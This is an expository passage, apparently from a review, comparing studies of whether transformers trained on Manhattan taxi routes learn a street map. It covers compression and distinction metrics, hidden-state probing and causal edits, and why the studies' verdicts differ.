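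Distinction tests whether a model can tell different states apart. For a pair of states, it uses the shortest sequences of moves that are possible from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model correctly predicts are possible from only one of the states. Precision is the share of the differences predicted by the model that are real.

For a practical test, they replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones, as if the driver had to take detours. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns show how many routes were still valid when detours replaced 10% or 75% of the moves:

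| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10 | 35 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 5 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever it could. When a route made an illegal move, the program added a new street, chosen so that as much of the rest of the route as possible made sense. For the random-walk model, the map included streets that pointed the wrong way and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map from those routes was much cleaner. They concluded that the models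 were very far from recovering the real street map.

Two of the measures are harsher than they look. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would also have poor recall, because it would give almost no probability to legal moves that waste time. Compression can punish very rare errors. If the continuations are about 70 moves long, the 30 of them contain 2,100 moves. A model that independently failed on one move in 3,000 would still pass only about half of the time:

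(1 − 1/3000)^2100 ≈ 0.50

The same strictness affects a test of general models that used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 21%. To pass the compression test, it had to judge up to five further statements the same way after two sets of statements that left the same seating arrangements possible. If it judged each further statement the same way 73% of the time, independently of the others, it would do so for all five about 21% of the time. It would still be inconsistent, but much less than a score of 21% might suggest.

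### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's hidden states at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in hidden-state space for that intersection. By finding which of these directions best matched a new hidden state, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections.

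They then changed the taxi's position inside the model by subtracting the direction for its actual intersection and adding the one for another intersection, where a different move led to the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the right move for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

A second test comes closer to showing that the model has a map. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into the model, gave it a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection came first out of more than 4,500 candidates for 77% of the streets. If the edit had only made one word more likely, the correct next intersection would not have come first so often.

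The map mainly represents connections. Linear probes could also predict latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the model uses those coordinates. The model does use a separate signal for the direction of the goal. When they removed this signal, over 99% of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached distant goals fell from 94% to 23%.

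A model with a good map can still make illegal moves because the directions that represent different intersections overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the model can confuse one intersection with another and make a move that would be legal there. This happens mostly late in a ride that is still far from its goal. Such moments made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test rides, but they accounted for 57% of the cases in which the taxi left the map. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so many mix-ups don't immediately lead to an illegal move. In its last layers, the random-walk model on small grids also grouped places by their available moves.

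This explanation weakens the earlier study's control. When a random mistake is inserted into a correct route, the remaining moves still fit the real streets. But a model that loses track of the taxi's position may keep producing moves that fit a different location, and the drawing program then has to add streets that don't exist. The same number of errors could therefore produce a much stranger map than random mistakes would.

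Compression also depended heavily on the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes fixed and moved only the goal, the score fell from 98% for nearby goals to 17% for distant ones. Yet in 99.8% of cases, the hidden states placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. The low scores came mostly from errors later in the ride, rather than from a failure to recognise that the routes had met.

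However, losing track of its position doesn't fully explain the model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, compression rose only from 52% to 69%, and success with detours chosen to be as unlikely as possible rose from 63% to 72%. Both would probably have risen more if uncertainty about its position were the model's only problem.

Short training was also part of the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same random walks six times instead of once. Their ordinary model scored 65% on compression and completed 85% of routes when random detours replaced 75% of its moves. Training it to also predict its own next hidden state raised these scores to 71% and 95%. A third model, which learned to predict several moves ahead, scored only 32% on compression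 but completed 87% of the routes with detours. Among these models, compression was therefore a poor guide to how often a model completed routes with detours.

### Why the verdicts differ

The clearest pattern is that models learn better maps from random walks than from shortest paths. This holds on the small grids and in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where a model trained on random games scored 98% on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0%. The amount of data is probably not the main reason, although the random-walk taxi model had more than the others. The model trained on shortest paths with traffic was the same size as the random-walk model and learned from 31 million routes, yet it did worse on compression than the smaller model trained on 2.9 million.

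A shortest path never shows what happens after a wrong turn, so a model can learn to predict such paths well while learning little about the streets they rarely use. When Beckmann and colleagues tested a shortest-path model, they could predict where a street led in 24% of cases, compared with 89% for the random-walk model. They could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections, but that figure probably understates what the model learned. Vafa and colleagues, who used a different probe and counted all positions together, recovered the current intersection 91% of the time.

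The studies also define a map differently. For Vafa and colleagues, a model recovers the map only if it accepts every legal route and no others. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether a representation inside the model matches the streets and guides the model's moves. The random-walk taxi model fails Vafa's test but largely passes Beckmann's. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes giving a model examples of a new task and checking whether its predictions depend on the underlying state. This is closer to testing whether a model can use its map for new tasks, as the city model partly did with places that had never appeared in its routes.

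For described layouts, it matters most how much of the map each model already has before it reads the prompt:

| Model | Learned in training | Supplied by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small grids | four rows and four columns | which name belongs where |
| Mazes | names of the cells | which cells are connected |
| Simulated city | places and roads | start and destination |
| Manhattan | intersections and streets | start, destination and moves so far |

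The Manhattan model provides the best causal evidence of a map, but its streets never change. In Wu's terms, this is evidence that it can use a map, not that it can make one from a description. The grid and maze models must work out part of the layout from every prompt, which makes them more relevant to described layouts. The causal evidence for them is weaker, since nobody has moved a place inside the grid model to see whether its answers change to match, and the edits to the mazes changed only individual links.
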